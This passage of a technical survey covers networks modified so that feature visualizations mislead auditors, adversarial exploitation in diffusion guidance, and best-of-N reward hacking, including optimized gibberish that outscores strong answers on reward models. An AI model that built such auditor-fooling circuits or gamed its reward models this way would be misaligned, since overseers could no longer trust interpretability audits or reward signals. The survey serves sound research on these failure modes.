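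A = max(0, D − M·E) + max(0, F − M·(1 − E))

where M is larger than any activation. On a photograph, E is 1, the first term is zero and A equals F. During feature visualization, E is 0, the second term is zero and A equals D. The unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut.

The detector's task is easy because visualizations start as noise and never resemble photographs. After training on ImageNet and 472,500 pictures from different stages of visualization runs, the detector was right 99.49% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues put such a circuit on every class output of the classifier Inception-V1, so that visualizing one class produced another class's visualization. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. With a small modification, a unit's visualization can show the Mona Lisa.

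Their second method needs no detector. It adds an extra filter to each unit that stays inactive unless the unit's activation exceeds the highest level that photographs produce. Feature visualization normally pushes activations well past that level, so the filter turns on and determines the resulting image. In a ResNet-50, all 512 units of one layer ended up with nearly identical visualizations, while accuracy on photographs didn't change. A version of this method also worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, lowering its accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points.

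Nobody expects ordinary training to produce circuits like these, but they show that an auditor can't rely on feature visualizations of a network someone else trained.

### Different paths through an unmodified network

Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a similar disconnect in an ordinary Inception-V1. If a cat visualization explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do. They chose ten classes at random, made ten visualizations of each with the 2017 method, and used rank correlation to compare the activations from visualizations and photographs in every layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

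In the first two-thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored close to 0, meaning that a cat visualization was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an airplane or a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third, near the output that the search was maximizing.

Because the visualizations are off-distribution, Geirhos and colleagues checked whether any unusual image would give this result. They used NINCO, a collection of photographs of things that aren't in any ImageNet class. In most layers, photographs of the same NINCO class were much more similar to each other than visualizations were to photographs of their own class. An ordinary change of subject matter therefore doesn't explain the result, although visualizations may be much further from the training data than NINCO is. The experiment covers only the class outputs of one older network and one visualization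 method, so newer methods might do better.

They also proved a more general limit on predicting a unit's responses from its extremes, meaning the inputs that give its highest and lowest activations and the values of those activations. For any network and any prediction method, there is another network with the same extremes on which the prediction is wrong for some input by at least half the unit's range. No method therefore has a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint. Networks trained in the ordinary way may be more predictable than this worst case, as the better-than-chance guesses of Borowski's participants suggest.

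### Whether the artifacts are informative

One could reply that the artifacts are evidence, which constraints hide. A fine pattern that raises a unit's activation shows something true about the unit. Olah and colleagues make the related argument that optimization in general separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely accompany those causes in photographs.

Research on adversarial inputs gives this reply some support. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) summarizes an influential 2019 account, according to which networks rely partly on patterns that help classify ordinary images but don't survive small changes to them. If so, some of what looks like noise to people could be useful to the classifier. The paper tested this idea on artificial data in which each feature was designed to be either fragile or robust, and found that adversarial training made networks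 drop exactly the fragile features.

But a unit can respond to a pattern that has little to do with what it detects in photographs. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called *superposition*, so the directions that represent different features overlap. If 100 unrelated features each overlap with a unit by 0.05, activating all of them at strength 1 raises the unit's activation by 5. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that adversarial inputs activate many interfering features at once, while clean inputs activate relatively few. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient for this kind of vulnerability but not necessary.

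Some of the fine pattern also comes from pooling and striding. Muzellec and colleagues found that a gradient with its high frequencies removed predicted the network's response to small changes almost as well as the original gradient. This part of an artifact reflects how the layers are arranged much more than what the network has learned.

An artifact therefore shows that the unit responds to that pattern. This matters to anyone using the unit as a scorer, because a search can find the same pattern again. The artifact doesn't show that the pattern plays any part in classifying photographs, which has to be tested with photographs. This is why Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses and other methods to test them.

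In an example from Olah and colleagues, the first visualization of one unit suggested that it responded to the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. They then generated several pictures at once, rewarding differences between them. Some of these pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture instead. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one of them showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

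## Guiding diffusion models with a classifier or without one

Gradient ascent on a classifier produces noise unless something, such as a generative model, keeps the picture realistic. *Diffusion models*, which underlie image generators such as Stable Diffusion, make a picture by removing noise in many small steps. *Guidance* changes each step so that the picture fits a class label or text prompt more closely.

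In training, a program mixes a picture x with random noise ε to get z = αx + σε, and a network learns to predict ε from z. Removing the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean picture, roughly the average of all the pictures that could have produced z. Sampling starts from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the clean picture, and the sampler moves z part of the way towards it, to a slightly lower noise level. The predicted noise, divided by −σ, also approximates ∇ log p(z), the direction in which noisy pictures become more probable. Diffusion researchers call this gradient the "score", which is unrelated to a scorer's output. If the network also receives a class label c, the same calculation approximates ∇ log p(z | c) instead.

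### Adding a classifier's gradient

Dhariwal and Nichol introduced *classifier guidance* in 2021. It adds a classifier's gradient to the diffusion model's:

∇ log p(z | c) + w · ∇ log p(c | z)

Here p(c | z) is the probability that a classifier assigns to class c, and the guidance weight w scales the classifier's gradient. The sum is the gradient of the logarithm of p(z | c) · p(c | z)^w, so the sampler targets a distribution proportional to that product. Suppose the diffusion model assigns equal probability to two pictures, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. With w = 1 the first picture becomes 3 times as likely as the second, and with w = 4 it becomes 81 times as likely.

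As the guidance strength w grows, the model generates fewer ambiguous pictures, so individual pictures look better and more typical of their class, but they vary less. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) illustrates this with three round clusters of points, one per class. Stronger guidance moves each class away from the other two and concentrates most of its points in a small region.

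The classifier acts as a scorer here, and the exponent w magnifies its errors. If it overestimates log p(c | z) by e for a picture, the target density for that picture is too high by a factor of exp(w·e). But probabilities can't exceed 1, which limits the damage. If the classifier gives the model's pictures of class c an average probability of 0.5, then with w = 4 no picture can become more than 16 times as likely as before. The target distribution is therefore protected in a similar way to best-of-N.

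However, the sampler doesn't sample exactly from this target distribution. At every step, it applies the formula to noisy pictures, which gives a different result from adding noise to the target distribution. Peng and Ma (2026), in *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching*, stress that guided sampling generally doesn't draw from the product distribution, so the limit of 16 doesn't carry over to guided sampling.

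### The adversarial-attack worry

Ho and Salimans pointed out that following a classifier's gradient during sampling could amount to an adversarial attack on that classifier. This would also cast doubt on the usual measures of picture quality, because they rely on classifiers too. The Inception score is high if a classifier assigns each picture confidently to a class and the pictures cover many classes. FID compares the features that such a network computes for generated and real pictures, and a lower score is better. Classifier guidance improved both measures, but perhaps only because its pictures had features that fool classifiers.

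To test this, they removed the classifier. By Bayes' rule, log p(c | z) equals log p(z | c) − log p(z) plus a constant, so its gradient is the difference between two gradients that a diffusion model can estimate itself. Substituting this difference into classifier guidance gives *classifier-free guidance*, written here for the predicted noise:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

The same network can predict with or without the label because training omits the label at random. Omitting it 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well. Each sampling step runs the network twice, once with the label and once without it.

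With perfect estimates, this would be the same as guidance by an ideal classifier. But a trained network can output any list of numbers at each point, and most such outputs aren't the gradient of any function. For example, a network could output the arrow (−b, a) at each point (a, b) of a plane. These arrows run in circles around the origin. If they were the gradient of a function, its value would increase all the way round a circle and be higher on returning to the starting point, which is impossible. So in general, the classifier-free sampler isn't following the gradient of any classifier's log-probability.

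Ho and Salimans got the following results on ImageNet pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 sampling steps:

| w | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

This is the same kind of tradeoff that classifier guidance produces, so both measures can improve without any classifier gradients. That is good evidence that guidance does more than fool classifiers, but it doesn't show how much of classifier guidance's own improvement is adversarial. The argument about circular arrows is weaker, because a network's output can be very close to a gradient without being one.

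The table also looks like overoptimization, since the Inception score keeps rising long after FID has started to get worse. A worse FID doesn't prove that individual pictures deteriorate, because FID penalizes lost variety as well as bad pictures, but Ho and Salimans did notice saturated colours at w = 3.

### How reliable a classifier's gradients are

Classifier guidance needs a classifier that works on noisy images, which usually has to be trained specially. Giving an ordinary classifier the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean image avoids this extra training. Shen, Jiang and colleagues found in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) that this approach makes adversarial gradients more likely.

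They prove that noise smooths a classifier's loss. If the loss lies between 0 and C, its average over random noise of size σ has a slope of at most about 0.8·C/σ, however steep the original loss is. A classifier trained on noisy pictures learns something close to this average, unlike an ordinary one. The limit on the slope loosens as sampling proceeds and the noise shrinks. With C = 10, it is 8 at σ = 1 and 800 at σ = 0.01.

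They also ran 1,000 gradient steps on random backgrounds, with no diffusion model involved. The noise-trained classifier's gradients produced recognizable roosters and goldfinches, whereas those of an ordinary ResNet-50 produced nothing recognizable. In one guided run, the target was an indigo bird. The classifier's loss fell to a low level even though the guidance failed, which is plain exploitation. Their remedy is to average the gradient over several random alterations of the picture, much as feature visualization does. (Another approach, which Kawar and colleagues took, is to guide with an adversarially trained classifier.)

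*Elucidating the Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a more favourable result with ordinary classifiers. It measured calibration, meaning how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. An ordinary ResNet that received the estimated clean pictures was better calibrated than a noise-trained classifier at high noise levels, but less well calibrated at low ones. In a test with 10,000 pictures, the FID was 8.27 with the noise-trained classifier, 7.17 with the ResNet, and 6.94 when the ResNet was used first and the noise-trained classifier for the last 50 of 250 steps.

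They then improved the ResNet's gradients without retraining it. Replacing its activation function, which has a sharp corner, with a smooth one lowered FID from 7.17 to 6.61. Further changes to the direction and timing of the guidance brought it to about 5.2. In the final comparison, on 50,000 pictures, the improved classifiers beat both standard methods:

| Guidance | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 5.91 |
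| Noise-trained classifier | 2.97 |
| Classifier-free | 2.43 |
| Improved ResNet-50 | 2.36 |
| Improved ResNet-101 | 2.19 |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since both found that a smoother classifier guides better, and their tasks differed. Ma and colleagues guided a diffusion model that already received the class label, so the classifier only had to sharpen the result. In the method that Shen and colleagues analysed, the classifier supplies all the information about the class. However, FID relies on a network trained on ImageNet, as the ResNets were, so some of the improvement could be of the kind that worried Ho and Salimans.

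A diffusion model can't make up for a bad enough classifier. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, generated single numbers from two classes, centred at −1 and 1. They varied the classifier while keeping the diffusion model and starting noise the same. With a linear classifier and a guidance weight of 1, a considerable share of the samples meant for one class ended up in the other.

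### Why guidance overshoots even with exact estimates

Text-to-image systems usually describe the strength of guidance by a *guidance scale* g = 1 + w, so that g = 1 means no extra guidance. In terms of the estimated clean picture, classifier-free guidance computes

unconditional estimate + g · (conditional estimate − unconditional estimate)

For g above 1, the result lies beyond the conditional estimate. For example, suppose a pixel's brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. If the estimate is 0.5 without the prompt and 0.8 with it, a scale of g = 7.5 gives 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.75, far brighter than white. Scales between 5 and 30 are typical for text-to-image models, according to *CFG++* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2024).

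Better networks wouldn't remove this problem, because even an exact classifier's output doesn't measure how typical an input is. Suppose the data are single numbers from two equally common classes, centred at −1 and 1, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. An exact classifier gives the number 1 a 99.97% probability of belonging to the upper class, and gives 3 an even higher one, although numbers near 3 are about 3,000 times rarer in that class than numbers near 1. This output is correct, because a number near 3 would almost certainly come from the upper class if it came from either. Peng and Ma prove that, for classes arranged in a ring, the exact probability of a class approaches 1 while the density of the data approaches zero as a point moves outward past that class.

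In this example, the distribution proportional to p(z | c) · p(c | z)^w would stay close to 1, because the classifier's probability is already near its maximum there. The overshoot comes from the early steps of sampling. Pure noise contains no information about the clean number, so the best estimate is 0 without the label and 1 with it. With a guidance scale of 3, the guided estimate is therefore 3. Later, when the sample's position reveals its class, the two estimates agree and the guidance fades, but much of the early displacement remains. With exact estimates and the noise schedule that Peng and Ma use, a sample that would have ended at 1 without guidance ends at about 1.5. About half of the guided samples lie above 1.5, compared with 16% of the real data in the class.

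Peng and Ma show that guidance can also draw neighbouring paths together, which reduces variety. Zhao and Schwing describe the same behaviour in terms of the boundary between classes. In their experiments, guidance bent the sampling paths away from this boundary, with or without a classifier. This helps when the model's worst samples lie near the boundary, but the classifier's gradient does not stop a sample from moving further once it is safely inside its class.

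When an explicit classifier guides a diffusion model, the gradient of p(c | z) depends on the positions of the other classes and can point into empty regions. Ma and colleagues partly fixed this by giving more weight to the joint probability of class and picture. In a simple model with normally distributed classes, the gradient of the joint probability points straight at the centre of the desired class. The change in weighting lowered FID from 6.20 to 5.27.

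### Remedies for oversaturation

*Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (Sadat, Hilliges and Weber, 2024) treats the guidance update and the estimated picture as vectors, and splits the update into a part parallel to the picture and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the parallel part only multiplies the picture by a constant. If that part is a tenth as long as the picture, a guidance scale of 15 multiplies every value by 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4, which raises contrast and saturation. Most of the improvement in quality comes from the perpendicular part. The paper's method, adaptive projected guidance (APG), shrinks or removes the parallel part, limits the length of the update and partly subtracts earlier updates.

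For EDM2-S, an ImageNet model, at a guidance scale of 4, APG lowered FID from 10.42 to 6.49 and average saturation from 0.46 to 0.33. Removing the projection raised saturation to 0.37 but FID only to 6.63, while removing the limit on step length raised FID to 7.93. The parallel part thus explains much of the excess colour, but limiting step length did more to lower FID.

*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) reports the same pattern in autoguidance, which extrapolates from a weak model's estimate past a strong model's. The parallel part made up 50–60% of the update's length. Pictures became oversaturated at guidance scales above about 2 with this part included, and above 2.5 to 3 with it removed.

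Chung and colleagues argue that extrapolation takes the sample off the *data manifold*, the thin region of the space of all possible pictures where realistic ones lie. They also fault ordinary guidance for using its extrapolated noise prediction in the second half of each step, when the sampler adds some noise back to the estimated clean picture. Their method, CFG++, instead adds back the noise that the network predicts without the prompt, and it keeps its estimate of the clean picture between the conditional and unconditional estimates.

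The measured gains were small. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 on captions from the COCO dataset, CFG++ lowered FID from 13.84 to 12.75 at the weakest guidance setting and from 21.23 to 20.88 at the strongest. Avoiding extrapolation in the formula didn't stop FID from getting much worse as guidance became stronger. Chung and colleagues note that ordinary guidance could reproduce CFG++ if its scale varied over the steps in a particular way, so the benefit may come from the timing of the guidance. *CACFG* (2026) describes a related method that guides only at intermediate noise levels, on the theory that early guidance pushes samples toward a few typical pictures and late guidance has little effect.

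*Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, by Song and Lai (2025), attributes oversaturation to broad areas of colour. When they removed the fine detail from the network's predictions during sampling, the pictures were still oversaturated. They argue that small updates in the same direction add up where the broad colours change little from step to step. Ten updates of +0.1 move a pixel by 1, while updates that alternate between +0.3 and −0.2 mostly cancel. Suppressing the slowly changing areas reduced oversaturation in their example pictures, but suppressing the fast-changing ones didn't and sometimes ruined the picture.

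Their correction weakens guidance in the slowly changing areas. For Stable Diffusion XL at a guidance scale of 15, FID was 112.68 with ordinary guidance, 105.83 with APG and 94.20 with their method. But at a scale of 5, ordinary guidance had the best FID of the three.

*Manifold-Optimal Guidance*, by Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), treats several of these methods as versions of one calculation. Each update should fit the prompt better at the lowest cost, and the methods differ in which directions they make costly. Ordinary guidance charges the same for every direction, while APG in effect makes one direction infinitely costly. Jia and colleagues use the diffusion model's own gradient without the prompt, which points towards more probable pictures and so roughly at right angles to the data manifold. Their basic version divides the part of the update along this direction by 10 and leaves the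 rest alone. A second version, Auto-MOG, also adjusts the strength of the guidance at each step. They compared the methods on DiT-XL/2, another ImageNet model, at a scale of 4:

| Method | FID | Saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier-free guidance | 19.14 | 0.37 |
| CFG++ | 12.45 | 0.34 |
| Song and Lai's correction | 10.12 | 0.32 |
| APG | 9.34 | 0.30 |
| Auto-MOG | 8.78 | 0.31 |

Such rankings depend on who runs the test. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 at a scale of 10, Song and Lai found their correction better than APG on FID (34.00 against 36.17), while Jia and colleagues found APG better (22.21 against 23.05). Each team ranked its own method first. The remedies also seem to help most when ordinary guidance is much too strong. When Jia and colleagues tuned the scale of ordinary guidance on Stable Diffusion XL, its best FID was 25.90, compared with 25.10 for Auto-MOG.

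Other approaches limit the overshoot more directly or repair it afterwards. Peng and Ma reduce the guidance whenever the guided estimate would be longer than a fixed multiple of the conditional one. With a multiple of 1.2, the estimate of 3 in the example above would be capped at 1.2. *Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator* (Zhang, 2026) traces some oversaturation to large steps in the numerical method. Changing one coefficient improved FID in all nine settings tested on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures.

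Zhao and Schwing train a second network to move finished samples towards similar real pictures. On CIFAR-10, this lowered FID from 16.34 to 7.49 at a guidance scale of 4, but made it slightly worse at 1.75. The model's best FID on this dataset, 1.85, came with no extra guidance.

The accounts overlap, and none fully explains guidance. *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) adds another, which is that guidance moves samples off the manifold because it doesn't conserve probability, as a sampler's flow must. According to *CACFG*, the earlier manifold, timing and projection accounts don't rigorously explain why guidance produces images that fit the condition even though it violates the equations of diffusion sampling.

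### Separating exploitation from overshoot

Unlike overshoot, exploitation requires an error in the scorer. In the failed indigo bird run, the classifier's loss was low even though the guidance had failed, so the score was wrong. An oversaturated picture of a dog is an example of overshoot. It still shows a dog, so even a perfect classifier would label it as one with high confidence.

Several findings suggest that classifier-free guidance oversaturates images mainly because it overshoots. In Ho and Salimans's experiment, the Inception score rose fivefold although the sampler never used the classifier that computes it. Errors peculiar to one network can't easily explain that rise. Autoguidance also oversaturates, although it extrapolates between a weak and a strong model rather than towards a class. Unconstrained gradient ascent on classifiers mostly produces high-frequency patterns, whereas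 oversaturation persists when high frequencies are removed.

The two problems need different remedies. A smoother or better-trained classifier leaves less error to exploit, but it wouldn't have helped in the two-class example, where the classifier was already exact. Limiting the length of each update helps there. It may also slow exploitation, but it can't make a misleading gradient useful.

Classifier-free guidance can still amplify errors in its two estimates, because it magnifies the difference between the estimates. If the errors are independent and equally large, a scale of 7.5 makes the guided estimate's error √(7.5² + 6.5²), or about 10, times as large as the error in either estimate. If the errors are identical, they cancel in the difference and guidance doesn't magnify them. Real errors probably fall between these cases, since one network makes both predictions. Overshoot can also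 make the errors worse by moving the sample to places where the network had little training data.

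## Picking the best of many samples with a reward model or verifier

Classifier guidance and feature visualization follow a scorer's gradient. Best-of-N can also exploit a scorer, even though it only draws N answers from a generator and returns the one with the highest score.

Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one answer is good. If each attempt is right 5% of the time, the chance that 100 attempts include a right one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Researchers call this chance *coverage*. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that a system can turn coverage into accuracy only if it has a checker that certifies correct answers. Few domains have such a checker. Proof assistants and answer keys are examples, and test suites for code come close, although a wrong program can pass a finite set of tests.

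Even a small rate of false passes can limit the accuracy of resampling. Suppose 5% of sampled programs are correct and all of these pass their tests, but so do 5% of the wrong ones. A system that keeps sampling until a program passes will be right 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05), or about 51%, of the time, and allowing more attempts can't raise this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that false positives limit resampling in this way, and that the best number of attempts is often small.

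With a learned scorer, accuracy may fall as N grows, rather than just level off. The scorer also ranks the high-scoring answers against each other, and a larger N selects from higher in that ranking, where wrong answers may be more common.

### Two early experiments

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) saw accuracy fall in this way in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They collected 8,500 grade-school maths problems, called GSM8K, and fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 to solve them. This generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. A second network, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct, with each solution labelled only by whether its final answer was right. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system returned the one the verifier rated highest. Using two networks of 6 billion parameters each, the system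 slightly outperformed a single answer from a fine-tuned model with 175 billion.

Accuracy rose as the number of sampled solutions increased to 400, then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that the risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly eventually outweighs the benefit of searching. The verifier had trained on solutions from the same generator, so ordinary samples were enough to expose its mistakes. Some of these mistakes may have come from the training labels, which counted a solution as correct if it reached the right number, even through flawed reasoning. The verifier may also have relied on fairly coarse cues, since verifiers much smaller than the generator still worked well.

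Letting several top-rated solutions vote on the final answer improved accuracy further. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 solutions, and among about the top 30 of 3,200. An overrated solution can't win such a vote unless others reach the same answer.

Measuring the rise and fall precisely requires true scores for a huge number of answers, and paying people to provide them is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the true ones. They used it to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They could then select answers with a small model and score them with the gold model.

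For best-of-N, the average gold score followed a simple curve:

R = d · (α − β·d), where d = √KL

The KL divergence is measured from the generator to the selected answers and grows roughly as log N. Scores are scaled so that the generator's average is 0 and the standard deviation of gold scores is 1. The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly overoptimization cancels it. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the peak would be at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 samples, with a gain of one standard deviation. The gain would not disappear entirely until 16 nats, or about 24 million samples.

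Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results from up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000 and found that it still fit. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. A reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance, whatever its size. Replacing the generator of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion reduced the gain from selection, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

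The gold model is itself a learned scorer, which is a weakness of the design. It has the same architecture as the smaller models it trains, and its labels contain no noise. Any mistake it shares with those models counts as true quality in this experiment, so the peak might have been different with human judges.

### When more samples must eventually hurt

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines inference-time reward hacking in terms of a method's strength, such as the number of samples N. Hacking occurs if the expected true reward is lower beyond some strength than at it, although the score and the KL divergence keep rising. The paper calls that strength the *hacking threshold*.

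Rank answers by the fraction u of the generator's answers that score lower, and let r(u) be the average true reward at rank u. The winner of N draws has density N·u^(N−1), so the expected true reward is

f(N) = ∫ r(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

As N grows, the winner's rank u approaches 1, so whether f(N) rises or falls eventually depends only on the slope of r near u = 1. If the true reward falls with rank there, f(N) eventually falls too, no matter how well the scorer ranks samples below the top.

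Suppose r(u) = u − u^100, so that the true reward rises with the score for the lower 95% of answers, then drops to zero over the top 5%. The integral gives f(N) = N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 100), which is 0.49 for one sample, 0.82 for ten and 0.49 again for a hundred.

Khalaf and colleagues also state that f(N) changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward. This seems to require that r itself change direction only once. For example, if the true reward is 0 for ranks below 0.5, 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, 0 from 0.9 to 0.999, and 1 above 0.999, then f(N) rises to 0.61 at N = 3, falls to 0.05 around N = 45, and is back at 0.63 by N = 1,000.

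When there is a single peak, the algorithm HedgeTune can locate it. It needs a sample of answers with both the scorer's ratings and true rewards, which might come from a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune converts the ratings to ranks and finds the N at which the average of r(u) · (1/N + log u) over the winners is zero, where r(u) is the true reward at rank u. The factor in brackets measures how the distribution of winners shifts as N increases. For N = 10, it is positive above rank 0.905 and negative below it, so an extra sample makes winners above that rank more common and all others rarer. At the right N, the true reward gained above the rank where the factor changes sign equals the amount lost below it. In the example with u^100, this happens at exactly N = 10.

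HedgeTune can also tune *soft best-of-N*, which picks one of the N answers with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). A large λ gives ordinary best-of-N, and λ = 0 ignores the scores. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relation between score and true reward for the top 5%. Soft best-of-N with a tuned λ achieved around 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50. They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one. When the true reward rose and then fell, tuning kept it at its peak. When the small model disagreed with the larger one throughout, the best setting was λ = 0.

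This calibration depends on the sample used, and it finds one setting for a whole collection of prompts, which may not suit a different collection. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) instead changes the selection rule so that a large N does no harm. The rule behaves like best-of-N up to a chosen number of samples, after which more samples no longer push the selection towards the extreme top of the ranking. As N grows, the output approaches a random draw from all answers that score above a fixed threshold.

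### Right and wrong answers compete for the top score

For problems with definite answers, best-of-N succeeds exactly when the highest-scoring right answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyse this comparison in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* using extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many draws.

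The first step from one sample to two depends only on typical answers. A second sample changes the outcome only when one answer is right and the other wrong, so accuracy rises if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. For large N the contest depends on the extremes. The largest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly

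μ + σ · √(2 log n)

The second term keeps growing while the mean stays put, so the group with the wider spread of scores eventually wins, even if its average is lower. With normally distributed scores there are four main cases:

| Higher average score | Wider spread | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises steadily |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls |
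| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls, then rises |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls steadily |

In the second case, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

n* = exp( (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2 · (σ_wrong − σ_right)²) )

n* is very sensitive to the spreads. If right answers score one point higher on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, then n* is about 3,000. Raising the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.3 lowers n* to about 260.

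Normally distributed errors that are independent of the true value can't make accuracy fall as N grows, but here the spread of the errors depends on whether the answer is right. Heavy tails can also be harmless in this account, provided the right answers have the heavier tail. Even when accuracy doesn't fall, the failure rate shrinks only about as fast as a power of N with normally distributed scores, whereas it shrinks exponentially in N with a perfect checker.

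Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score existing sets of 10,000 answers, covering 2,878 pairings of a maths or programming problem with a generator. Right answers scored higher on average, but for most of the reward models the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out, as in the second case. This may be why performance so often rises and then falls. But the theory describes one problem at a time, while Cobbe's and Gao's curves average over many problems, and performance may still be improving on some when it has begun to decline on others.

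The theory also suggests a method for deciding when to stop sampling. After drawing at least 32 samples, the method fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores so far and assumes that the one with the higher mean represents the right answers. It stops once the number of samples exceeds the estimated n*. It needs no correct answers for calibration. On datasets where one reward model's accuracy began to fall as samples were added, the method beat ordinary best-of-N with far fewer samples. Where accuracy rose steadily, it brought no improvement. If wrong answers score higher on average, the method classifies them as right.

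### Choosing actions for a robot

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied best-of-N to a simulated robot arm. At each decision, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements, proposed N short sequences of movements. A verifier predicted the next five control steps of each sequence and scored them, giving equal weight to safety and progress towards the goal. The robot followed the highest-scoring sequence for five steps, then the process repeated.

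The verifier was a physics simulator with deliberate errors, not a learned network. One version added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The same simulator without errors served as a perfect verifier. The robot made ten attempts at each of 60 tasks, and an attempt counted as a safe completion if the robot reached the goal without breaking any safety constraint.

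| Selection | Safe completion | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| N = 75, noisy positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| N = 75, arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| N = 75, arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| N = 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Averaged over the three kinds of error, selection with the imperfect verifiers raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, although with 600 attempts at N = 1, part of this small gain could be chance. The verifiers' errors hurt safety much more, since the perfect verifier more than halved the violations and the imperfect ones barely reduced them.

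Some groups of tasks did worse with more samples. In the hardest tasks involving simulated human hands, with an arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% (41 of 50) at N = 30 to 70% (35 of 50) at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues picked this group after seeing the results, but a larger set of runs showed a similar drop, from 77% to 64%. The predicted reward also fell, so this isn't a clear case of predicted reward rising while true reward falls. A frying pan task with noisy positions comes closer. Between N = 5 and N = 75, the predicted reward of the chosen actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their reward in the accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed this task, though it always did with the perfect verifier.

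Another analysis isolates the effect of selection by reusing the same saved decisions. For each decision, it picked the best-scoring candidate that the verifier predicted to be safe, first from the first 5 of the 75 candidates and then from progressively more of them. The chosen candidate actually broke a constraint in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with all 75. Part of this increase may come from 268 decisions that the 5-candidate count leaves out because the verifier predicted that none of the first 5 candidates were safe. Filtering by predicted safety can't remove the choices that broke a constraint, because they had all passed that filter.

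Soft best-of-N helped in some conditions. With suitable settings, it raised safe completion at N = 75 from 48.7% to 53.0% for the weak arm and from 47.8% to 52.2% for the strong arm, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% with noisy positions. The 53.0% and 52.2% results are higher than the perfect verifier's 49.8%. This may be due to chance, or to the fact that even an accurate score over the next five steps only roughly predicts whether the task will be finished.

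### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Best-of-N reveals only the errors that a generator's own answers trigger. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested how large a reward model's errors can be on other text, by optimizing meaningless text against two strong reward models. One of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. On 100 prompts, it gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5, and gave two kinds of optimized gibberish averages of 33.6 and 43.8. It scored 97.6% of the first kind and all 800 texts of the second higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

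Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5, so the reward model doesn't overrate unfamiliar text in general. The high scores go to particular strings that a search has to find. The second reward model, built on Qwen, showed the same pattern with smaller margins.

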